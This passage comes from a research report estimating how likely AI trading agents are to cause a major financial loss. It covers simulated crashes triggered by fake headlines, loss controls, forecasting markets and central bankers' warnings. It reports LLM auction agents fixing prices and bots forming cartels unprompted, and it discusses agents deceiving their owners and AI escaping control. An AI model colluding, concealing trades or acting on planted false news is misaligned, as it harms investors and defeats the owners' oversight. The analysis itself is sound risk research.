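Wang and Saxena then tested three fast models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave the model 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon and listed recent prices. Half of the descriptions also included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to buy, sell or hold.

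DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They almost always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if its position had already lost money, and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares.

The paper also tests four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In one of them, in August 2000, a 23-year-old who had bet against the shares of Emulex, an American maker of network equipment, sent out a fake press release in the company's name. It said that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating and that Emulex would restate its profits. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. The price recovered most of that the same day, but prosecutors estimated that investors who had sold lost about $110 million. A hoax about one company therefore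 passed the threshold for a major incident without any AI agents.

All three models sold everything in response to the Emulex release, which had been rewritten to name a different company. They differed in their reactions to two other hoaxes, the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time, while Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

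Some of the apparent caution came from memorized training data. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. With the name changed to "the President", it sold in 96%. New hoaxes would not be in a model's training data.

The models had to place an order immediately and could not search for a second report. Luna's replies suggest that an agent with web access might have looked for one. The test therefore shows how a model reacts to a headline it cannot check. Agents built on many of the published designs would also be unable to check headlines.

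### Crashes with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena next simulated an hour of trading in one stock, with up to 800 agents that copied the models' decisions. Each agent managed 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, because the most popular published design took at least that long. The agents did not all decide at the same second. Other traders, called value traders, knew the stock was worth $100 and bought whenever it fell below that price.

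A fake headline hardly moved the market without agents. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it did so in 92% of runs. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. The price typically fell by nearly 10%, then recovered within minutes.

Some agents also worsened crashes they had not started. In one simulation without agents, a large sale lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 crash. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%, because they sold as their losses grew. With 800 Gemini agents, the fall was 11.6%. Luna agents made no difference because they ignored price changes.

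The DeepSeek result does not depend much on chance variation in the model's answers. The authors had nine answers for each market state, and when they redrew them at random, the fall usually stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. One Gemini result was much less stable. After a smaller sale in a market with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from none to all, depending on which answers were drawn.

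Limit Up-Limit Down, the US trading pause for single stocks, did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets its limits fell along with the stock's price. The pause did start in the larger crash, where it reduced the fall with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

### How far the assumptions drive the result

A short calculation reproduces much of the simulation. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price drops below $100. If someone sells q shares a second, the price should settle about q ÷ 80 dollars below $100, where purchases match sales. The outside sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes is about 733 shares a second, which gives a fall of $9.17, or about 9.2%, as in the simulation.

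The same calculation works less well for the agents. The headline reaches 14 in 15 of the 400 agents, and they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. The calculation gives a fall of $5.83, but the price falls nearly $10 in the simulation. The rest of the fall probably comes from two other assumptions. Agents sell in blocks of 300 shares, and each share sold can lower the price by up to five times as much once the market becomes volatile.

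The crash therefore depends largely on how many shares the agents sell, how quickly they sell them and how much the value traders buy. The language models determine only how many agents sell. Wang and Saxena changed the assumptions one at a time. The results below are for DeepSeek agents, except in the row that mixes all three models.

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crash with 200 agents | Runs that crash with 400 agents |
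|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents with five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

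A threshold still exists under nearly all of these changes, but its position moves. Timing matters most. When agents decide at different intervals, their sales spread out and 400 agents rarely cause a crash, though 600 still do in 97% of runs. A news alert that triggered every agent immediately would concentrate their sales and make a crash more likely.

The simulated agents are also much richer than typical real ones. Each holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood contains about $1,700. If the stock made up 5% of a typical account, 400 simulated agents would hold as much of it as 144,000 real accounts, which is nearly all the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September. That many accounts might hold a very popular stock, but such a stock would trade in a much deeper market than the simulated one.

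The authors estimate that a market five times as deep would need about 1,500 agents to crash, which they compare to 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. This comparison is too alarming because those 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of the stock, as much as 27,000 average accounts would hold if they put all their money in it.

Losses in the simulation are small too. With 400 agents, the owners lose 5.2% of $12 million, or about $620,000. To lose $100 million at the same percentage, they would have to hold $1.9 billion of the stock, nearly eight times the money in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts. Other investors could also lose money, but the simulation doesn't include any with stop-loss orders or borrowed money.

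Some simplifications make the simulated market safer than a real one. The value traders always know the true price and never stop buying, whereas many buyers withdrew in 2010. Other simplifications make it more dangerous, because no company denies the false report and no agent tries to confirm it.

### Controls outside the model

The simulation is better evidence about controls, because it compares the same market with and without each one. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

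| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits on each agent's losses and position | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| No trading on news without a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

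The halt, which does not involve the language model, stops agents from placing orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, but does not sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with stop-loss orders that sold the shares at the same point, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the 3% threshold, as the cascade formula predicts when n reaches 1.

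Faster agents did not help either. DeepSeek agents that decided every minute instead of every four deepened the 9.2% fall to 35.9%.

Requiring a second source works only if the sources are independent. When another website copied the hoax and half of the 400 agents accepted it as confirmation, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The halt also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, about 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents, though a less sensitive trigger made this less frequent.

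All the simulated agents had the same controls, but real ones would not have. An owner who switches off the halt could sell before everyone else, so brokers are probably better placed than customers to apply it.

### Whether different models act alike

Mixing three models barely reduced the number of crashes in the simulation, because all three sold on the headline. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined such similarities more generally in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and true value, and measured how closely each pair of models matched in their remaining behaviour.

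More capable pairs acted more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. This matters because the variance of the average behaviour of N models, a measure of how unpredictable it is, equals

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one model's behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models. Only the first part shrinks as N grows. The authors found a variance of 0.021 for one model and a lower limit of 0.010 for any number of models, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. By that measure, even a thousand models would be worth only about two independent ones.

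The evidence for a link with capability is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. Weak models may also match others less closely because their answers are more erratic. With so few models, the study could also easily have missed an effect of two models coming from the same company.

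*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which ten agents betting on the answers to questions tended to be wrong together on the hard ones. Wang and Saxena cite the paper's estimate that ten agents trained to give answers people prefer were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The experiment relied mainly on one small model from 2024, so it is better evidence about copies of one model than about a mixture of different models.

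Similar instructions can also make agents behave alike. Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market of language-model agents in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that similar prompts led those agents to behave similarly. If thousands of customers copied the same popular instructions, their agents might therefore behave much alike even if they used different models.

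The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, compares language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. The partners plan to look for what causes the agents to make correlated decisions, find out whether stress amplifies the correlation and test ways to change the agents' behaviour. The BIS had reported no results when it last updated the project's page in June.

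### When agents steady prices

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues started with traders who bought and sold at random, then gradually replaced them with language-model agents. The stock's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and then fell to $90. The price tracked this value more closely when there were more agents, because the agents had good information about the value and traded towards it.

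Every agent then received the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower one. When agents did all the trading, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Ordinary mixed commentary did not cause such an increase. Real agents would rarely see only one side of an argument, so the test resembles a coordinated attack more than a day of bad news.

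Other experiments also found calm markets when agents could work out what an asset was worth. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language-model traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did and did not reproduce large bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that prices stayed close to underlying value in markets made up of a single advanced model. Prices varied more with some mixtures of models, so mixing models can sometimes make a market less stable, but the paper examined only one such mixture in detail.

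Agents may also resist investment fads. In an experiment by Garcia (2026), signs that a stock was going viral cut the agents' demand for it by 45%, whereas human investors tend to buy more of such stocks.

The clearest evidence against herding comes from Federal Reserve experiments described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. Agents relied mostly on their own information and copied others less than people did. Earlier trades led agents to ignore their own hint in at most 5% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and in those cases the agents traded against the crowd.

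These experiments measured imitation, but agents that all read the same false headline can sell together without copying anyone. The private hints also varied between traders, whereas a headline is the same for everyone. The Federal Reserve results are therefore reassuring about rumours that spread through prices, but much less reassuring about false news that reaches every agent directly.

### Agents that cooperate against other investors

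Agents could also cause losses by cooperating. Three researchers found that relatively simple trading bots formed price-fixing cartels in a simulated market without being told to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025). This report counts such bots as trading programs if they follow learned rules rather than use a language model.

Language models can collude more openly. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on an online forum, describes a simulated auction in which a seller running on Grok 4 proposed taking turns to win the highest bid and told the other sellers what to charge. The sellers could message each other, which would leave evidence in a real market. Another language model scored how illegal their behaviour was, so the scores are less convincing than the messages themselves.

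More recent research by the Wharton professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein concerns trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit them, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). For example, several agents might buy a stock at $50, knowing it is worth only $50. Their purchases raise the price to $55, trend followers push it to $65, and the agents sell to them before it drops back, leaving the trend followers with the loss.

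In Wang and Saxena's tests, DeepSeek tended to sell after steep falls, which suggests that some AI agents could be the victims. In another simulation, a trading program learned to use a language model's social media posts to mislead a trader that followed market sentiment. That raised the program's profits by about 50%, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

Price fixing would rarely count as a major incident, because it costs many investors a little on each trade over a long period. A scheme against trend followers could qualify if the agents had chosen it themselves and it ended in a single crash. Such a scheme might be hard to prove, since agents can coordinate by watching each other's trades without exchanging messages.

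### From a threshold to a yearly probability

The simulations are convincing evidence that a shared reaction to false news can cause a crash once enough agents hold the same asset. But the 100% crash rate applies only to the conditions the researchers set, and they do not estimate how often those conditions occur. The yearly rate of such incidents would also depend on how many believable hoaxes appear, how many agents hold the affected asset, whether the agents' controls work and how much other investors lose.

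Suppose ten convincing hoaxes about companies appear each year. If one in 1,000 causes a $100 million loss through agents' sales, the rate of such losses is 0.01 a year and the chance of at least one in a year is about 1%. If one in 20 does, the rate is 0.5 and the chance is 39%. Wang and Saxena's results are compatible with both one in 1,000 and one in 20.

Data on agents' holdings would narrow that range more than another simulation would. Economists already measure herding by testing whether traders end up on the same side of the market more often than they would by chance. None of the studies that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviewed had applied such a test to live trading by agents. Robinhood could run one on its own records.

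## Forecasts and official warnings

People on two forecasting sites have put probabilities on events similar to a major financial incident caused by AI agents. Simulated markets don't provide a yearly rate for real incidents. The closest forecast, from May 2026, was a 25% chance that an AI system would escape control and cause more than $100 million of damage that year. It came from 26 people betting play money. It includes accidents outside finance and excludes thefts by people using AI. Central bankers have repeatedly warned about AI agents but have not put a probability on a major incident.

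### Published probabilities

Metaculus combines the probabilities that its users submit. Manifold runs markets in which people bet on an outcome, mostly with play money called mana (Ṁ), and the price serves as the probability.

dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked Metaculus users about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The users gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. In October 2025 the same page also showed forecasts for two broader questions about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032.

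The Manifold market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers incidents in 2026 that cause "over $100 million in damages". A second market, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, covers cases in which a company worth more than $10 billion loses $1 billion, goes bankrupt or loses half its market value because of an agent its own staff started. A third, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths alone would reach the threshold.

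| Event | Chance | Date of forecast | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032 | 80% | October 2025 | 141 |
| AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032 | 40% | October 2025 | 41 |
| AI causes $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 | 34% | July 2025 | 70 |
| The same by the end of 2030 | 71% | July 2025 | 70 |
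| AI loss of control causes over $100 million of damage in 2026 | 25% | 9 May 2026 | 26 |
| Large company suffers serious damage from its own agent in 2026 | 21% | 19 April 2026 | 7 |

The 2026 figures are out of date. If the risk of a loss-of-control incident were spread evenly over the rest of the year, a 25% probability on 9 May would have fallen to about 3% by 6 December, because only 25 days were left.

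### Which events would count

Suppose AI agents caused three events like those described earlier: a firm loses $460 million, as Knight Capital did; a thief's agent, acting on its own, takes $285 million from a DeFi service; and a flash crash like the one in May 2010 costs investors $300 million. All three would be major incidents, although the theft belongs in a separate count. The forecasting questions would treat them very differently.

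| Question | Knight-style loss | DeFi theft | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction, $1 billion | No, too small | No, too small and not a malfunction | Unclear, depends on whether temporary falls count |
| AI incident, $1 billion or 100 deaths | No, too small | No, too small | No, the rules exclude crashes that soon recover |
| Loss of control, $100 million | Probably yes | No, a person misused the agent | Unclear |
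| Damage to a large company | No, Knight was worth far less than $10 billion | No, an outsider ran the agent | No, unless one large company's own agent did it enough damage |

Only the loss-of-control market covers incidents of the right size, and its rules for measuring harm and determining cause are loose. They count "economic harm from market disruptions" but don't specify whether that includes a price fall that reverses. They also exclude any system that was "operating as designed (even if harmful)", which might describe every agent in a crash caused by herding.

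The market on large companies has clearer rules about cause. After a trader asked about an AI's faulty code costing $1 billion, the market's creator added that code approved by a person would not count. Moonwell's loss would be excluded under this rule because a person approved the code.

Even if the exchange's AI tool turned out to have acted by itself in the Binance theft, the company market would probably resolve no, because it excludes agents acting on harmful instructions. The loss-of-control market might also resolve no, on the grounds that people had misused the tool.

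All these forecasts also cover events outside finance. An airliner crash caused by an AI pilot could settle the $1 billion market, and an agent that erased a software company's data could settle either of the other two. If financial events made up a fifth of the risk in the loss-of-control market, its 25% would imply about a 6% chance of a financial event. One fifth is a guess, because the market price does not separate the risk by type of incident.

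### Thin trading

By 19 April, seven people had traded a total of Ṁ922 in the company market, less than the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold offers new users. Trades in the loss-of-control market totalled about Ṁ3,000 by 9 May. One confident newcomer could have moved either price a long way, and nobody stood to gain much by correcting it.

The $1 billion market had more traders, but its prices imply a strange pattern of risk. If P is the chance of an incident by the end of one year and Q is the chance by the end of the next, the chance of a first incident in that next year, given none before, is

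(Q − P) ÷ (1 − P)

For 2026 to 2030 this gives 22%, 17%, 15%, 4% and 36%. There is no obvious reason for the risk to almost disappear in 2029 and then jump in 2030. More likely, few people had bothered to correct the price for 2029.

The Metaculus and Manifold figures are also hard to reconcile. Metaculus's 80% chance over a little more than six years implies a steady rate of about 0.26 events a year. If losses follow the power law estimated from trading program faults (α = 0.6), events above $100 million should be four times as common as those above $1 billion, or about one a year. Manifold's loss-of-control price implies a rate of about 0.44 a year. Some of the gap may come from the deaths that the Metaculus question counts, and some is probably noise.

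### What officials have warned of

Jonathan Hall is an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system. On 15 October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His statement did not rule out a major incident like Knight's loss, which was not systemic because it did not threaten the financial system as a whole.

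Thirteen months later, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This does not contradict his earlier statement, which was about the present rather than what agents might do.

Breeden came closest to a statement about likelihood in June, when she urged authorities to treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely, but she was discussing cyberattacks and the software patches that firms rush out to prevent them. She also warned, without predicting it, that trading agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones.

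In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also examined how markets might react if agents at different institutions responded to similar information. However, much of the report's summary concerns borrowing to fund AI investment. A crash in AI companies' shares would confirm that part of the warning even if no agent had caused a loss.

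Hall and Breeden both sit on the committee, so these warnings are closer to one opinion than to three.

Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential is overhyped*). In November 2026 he shifted his emphasis to the risk that false inputs, or a flaw shared across many systems, could disrupt markets more broadly. He did not estimate the likelihood or cost of either scenario.

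Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, described the most extreme scenarios to central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole in August. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that agents may learn to predict people much better than people can predict them. If prices fall and a human trader cannot tell why the agents are selling, she will hesitate to buy because the price might fall further, and the market loses a buyer when it needs one. Many buyers withdrew in much the same way in May 2010.

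Brunnermeier also worries about agents that hide unauthorised trades, as Nick Leeson did at Barings and Jérôme Kerviel did at Société Générale. Both men cost their banks more than $1 billion. An agent that deceived its owner as successfully as they did could lose more than any of the faulty trading programs counted earlier. Brunnermeier intends these as scenarios to prepare for, not forecasts, and he thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks.

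Breeden suggested exploring kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Brunnermeier considers the protection they offer partly an illusion, because a sudden shutdown would interrupt trades that firms were using to reduce their risk, trigger demands for more collateral and remove the programs that supply most of the liquidity. He would rather keep a separate, slower market for human traders, which could stay open if AI trading failed.

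Saphir reported for Reuters that people at the meeting thought the paper helped frame the debate but central bankers were more concerned with nearer-term problems.

The number of warnings is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because officials are blamed more for dismissing a crash that happens than for predicting one that doesn't. About 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a main risk, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how likely they think a loss is, and some may have been thinking of AI share prices.

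### Bank runs by agents

Barr's most specific example is a bank run. In Milan on 16 November, he described agents that automatically move their owners' deposits when they detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank, which could shorten a run to minutes.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, failed in March 2023 with no AI agents involved. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. Many of the customers were companies that shared the same investors and heard the same advice. Most of the money was above the deposit insurance limit, so they had good reason to withdraw it quickly.

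Agents would make the most difference at a bank that could survive a slow run but not a fast one. Suppose customers want to withdraw an amount W, and the bank has cash C and can borrow b an hour against its assets. It can pay everyone if the run lasts at least t hours, where

C + bt = W

A bank with $8 billion of cash that can borrow $3 billion an hour needs four hours to cover $20 billion of withdrawals. It survives if people take a working day to move their money, but if agents move it in half an hour, the bank is $10.5 billion short. Selling that amount of bonds at a 1% discount would cost it $105 million, enough to count as a major incident.

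Corporate depositors could cause such a run without millions of consumers taking part. Two thousand companies with $10 million each hold $20 billion in deposits, nearly all of it uninsured, and their treasury departments have more reason than households to automate the search for a safe bank.

The causal test would be hard to apply. Silicon Valley Bank would probably have failed even if its customers had taken a week to withdraw their money, so agents that withdrew a similar bank's deposits in ten minutes might not have caused its losses. The agents would have caused the losses only if the bank could have raised enough money during a slower run.

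*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as the main obstacles to such runs. Inertia is a weaker obstacle for agents than for people, since an agent does not find it tedious to open an account. The technical hurdles are more convincing, because a bank can limit how much an agent transfers in a day or require the customer to confirm a large payment. According to EconoTimes, Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. Banks can therefore detect at least some of these agents, but the attempts also show that customers or software firms are using agents without waiting for permission.

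### The case that agents add little

Sceptics can fairly point out that models already drive much of the trading in liquid shares, currencies and government bonds, as Adrian (2026) told a European Central Bank conference. These programs react in fractions of a second and handle far more money than AI agents do. Conventional programs and human investors have produced a market-wide crash about once every two years, so a few slow AI agents with small accounts would hardly change that rate.

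Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) predicted that current forms of AI would amplify existing threats to financial stability. If so, regulators already know most of the remedies.

The economist Raghuram Rajan made a similar case in *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, which questions whether people are any easier to understand than AI or any more likely to do what their employers want. Finance already deals with opaque traders by requiring capital and collateral, limiting leverage and making people share in the losses they cause. A lender with enough collateral does not need to know why a fund's agent lost money. Rajan also suggests that AI might buy while people are panicking, which fits the experiments in which agents traded towards an asset's true value.

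Rajan treats correlated behaviour as perhaps the greatest danger, but he doubts that agents will all behave alike. His slides show three chatbots rewriting "Mary had a little lamb" in different ways. This is a poor test, because models can write differently and still trade alike. The three models that Wang and Saxena tested usually sold everything after reading the same fake headline. Rajan also cites better evidence, a study by Anand and colleagues which found that language models coordinated less than simpler learning programs.

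Rajan also mentions portfolio insurance, a strategy that led many funds to sell share-index futures as prices fell in October 1987. The episode shows that investors can herd disastrously without AI, which supports the sceptics' view that agents are not a new kind of danger. It also shows that a shared rule can do great harm even when the people following it fully understand it.

Even if the sceptics are right about the total risk, a major incident could still happen soon. If AI agents replace clerks who make typing errors, a bank's total losses might fall while agents cause a growing share of them. Citigroup, for example, could avoid another mistaken order like the one in 2022 and still suffer the first major incident caused by an AI agent.

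The sceptical case is strongest for herding in large markets, where agents would trade alongside many faster programs. It is weakest for company payments and crypto wallets, where an agent often replaces a person and no exchange can pause or cancel what it does.

### Whether forecasters expect too little

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress. In 2021, entrants in a forecasting contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by mid-2022. The best score was about 50%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, have also underestimated how quickly models would improve on such tests.

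Forecasts of accidents have a much shorter record, and it does not show the same error. The infrastructure disaster that Metaculus users rated at 1% did not happen. In July 2025 the $1 billion market on Manifold gave a 15% chance of an incident by the end of that year, and no widely reported event fits its rules. If both forecasts were right, there was an 84% chance that neither event would happen, so these results do not show that forecasters overestimate the risk of accidents either.

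Errors in forecasting AI capability may not carry over to forecasts of a financial incident, mainly because an incident also depends on adoption. A model can set a record on a mathematics test the day it is released, but it cannot lose $100 million until someone gives it access to the money. Breeden warned in June that trading firms' cautious use of agents could change quickly, but in November Barr said that few firms used generative AI for autonomous trading.

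The yearly rate of incidents is roughly exposure multiplied by the number of major failures per dollar exposed. Forecasters who underestimate AI will probably also underestimate exposure, because people give more money to agents that perform well. But better agents may also make fewer mistakes. If exposure is twice as high as expected and failures per dollar are half as frequent, the rate of incidents does not change.

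Theft is different because more capable agents are better at stealing and don't need a bank's permission to act. Stronger defences offset some of this, but the forecasters' record gives more reason to raise an estimate for attacks than one for errors. Greater capability could make herding more or less likely, because more capable models acted more alike in the experiments by Ross and colleagues but might also be better at recognising a hoax.

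## Estimating probability, size and market

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers: how often large losses have happened in an activity, the share of that activity AI agents carry out, and how much more or less often agents fail than the people or programs they replace. If r is the past annual rate, s is the agents' share and k is the ratio of failures, the chance of at least one loss in t years is

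P = 1 − exp(−r × s × k × t)

Public records give rough values for r. Nobody has good data on s or k, so those two have to be judgements.

### Trading failures

Suppose trading programs cause a loss of at least $100 million once every eight years, or 0.125 times a year, and agents take over 10% of their work. If agents are as reliable as the programs, the expected number of such losses caused by agents over three years is 0.125 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.0375, and the chance of at least one is about 4%. If agents fail ten times as often, that chance is about 31%.

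The earlier counts give rates on either side of that round figure. Program faults at single firms have caused 0.08 such losses a year, and including market-wide crashes raises the rate to 0.21.

| Past losses of at least $100 million | Agents equally reliable (k = 1) | Fail 3 times as often | Fail 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 a year (single firms) | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.125 a year (illustration) | 4% | 11% | 31% |
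| 0.21 a year (with market-wide crashes) | 6% | 17% | 47% |

The results cover three years and assume a 10% share, which is much higher than today's because few firms yet let generative AI trade on its own.

A firm could easily miss a tenfold rise in the risk of a very large loss, so the right-hand column may not be too pessimistic. If the firm's programs had a 1 in 5,000 chance of such a loss each year and its agents had a 1 in 500 chance, it could still expect to wait 500 years for the first one. It would notice a tenfold rise in small mistakes much sooner and withdraw the agents.

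### Thefts

The same formula works for the attack route, where s is the share of thefts that agents carry out by themselves and k is 1. If there are five thefts a year of at least $100 million each, and agents carry out 5% of them by themselves, the expected number of such thefts by agents over two years is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39%.

The figure of five roughly matches the number of incidents in 2026, counting those at the exchanges Binance and Bitget, the bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and two DeFi services. If we use only the DeFi average since 2020, which is 1.9 a year, the chance is 17%. The 5% is a guess, since nobody has confirmed a large theft by an autonomous agent.

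Thefts also come in clusters. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) compiles 1,075 DeFi losses between 2020 and May 2026 and rejects a steady random process for five of the seven kinds of service. Clustering makes little difference to the estimate. If the yearly number of large thefts is equally likely to be two or eight, the average is still five, and the chance falls only from 39% to 37%.

Counting attacks affects the estimate more than most other choices do. Over the same two years, the trading illustration gives a probability of about 2% if agents are equally reliable and 22% if they fail ten times as often. Including thefts raises the 2% estimate to 41%.

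### When nothing has happened yet

A different method uses only the absence of a major incident so far. It starts with a prior, a set of weights showing how plausible each annual rate r seemed before any evidence. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, weights each rate in proportion to 1/√r, which favours low rates without ruling out high ones. After T years without an event, each weight shrinks by exp(−rT), the chance that a rate of r would have produced none. Averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance of at least one event in the next t years:

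P = 1 − √(T ÷ (T + t))

Agents have controlled money in public for about two years, since the Freysa contest of November 2024. With T = 2, the chance of a first major incident is 18% over one year (t = 1) and 42% over four years (t = 4).

When there are no past events to count, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend t ÷ (T + t), where T is the time observed without an event and t is the forecast period. This is equivalent to treating every rate as equally plausible beforehand. With a two-year record, it gives 33% for one year and 67% for four. They also consider weighting each rate r in proportion to 1/r, but call the result absurd because it gives an event that has never happened no chance of occurring. They warn that their own rule gives too high a probability when the record is short and there is good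 reason to expect a long wait.

Growing exposure makes the 18% too low, because the formula assumes next year will have the same exposure as each of the past two. Exposure can replace time in the formula. If the money agents control doubles every year, the past two years contain 1 + 2 = 3 units of exposure and next year contains 4, so the chance is 1 − √(3 ÷ 7), or 35%. If next year's exposure is ten times that of the past two years combined, the chance is 70%, but that figure comes almost entirely from the prior.

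The method also doesn't account for the size of the loss. No agent is known to have lost $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, so the method gives the same 18% for all three. It is useful as a rough check on the lowest threshold, but not on the higher ones.

### How long new technologies took to fail

The time from a technology's adoption to its first major failure provides another reference class. Three cases have reasonably clear dates.

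| Technology | First use | Take-off | First major failure | Time from first use | Time from take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance | March 1981 | March 1984 | 19 October 1987 | 6.6 years | 3.6 years |
| High-speed trading of US shares | About 1998 | October 2006 | 6 May 2010 | About 12 years | 3.6 years |
| The DAO | 30 April 2016 | 25 May 2016 | 17 June 2016 | 48 days | 23 days |

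Portfolio insurance aimed to keep an investor's losses within a set limit by using computer-generated instructions to sell. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O’Brien’s Image Marred in ‘Meltdown’* (1987), the firm that pioneered it started with a $500,000 test account. Business grew slowly until the manufacturer Manville put its entire $350 million pension fund into the programme in March 1984. By the summer of 1987, the strategy covered about $61 billion, or about $100 billion according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Mark Rubinstein*.

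On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. San Diego Gas & Electric, which had bought protection meant to limit its losses to 5%, lost 17% to 20% of a $350 million pension portfolio. That is $42 million to $53 million more than the limit, so two or three such customers would bring the excess losses to $100 million.

The start of high-speed trading is harder to date. The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011) traces its growth to rules the SEC introduced in 1998. But according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most trading in its listed shares until October 2006, when the exchange opened its quotes to fully automated trading. Daily trades in those shares rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009, and the flash crash came in May 2010.

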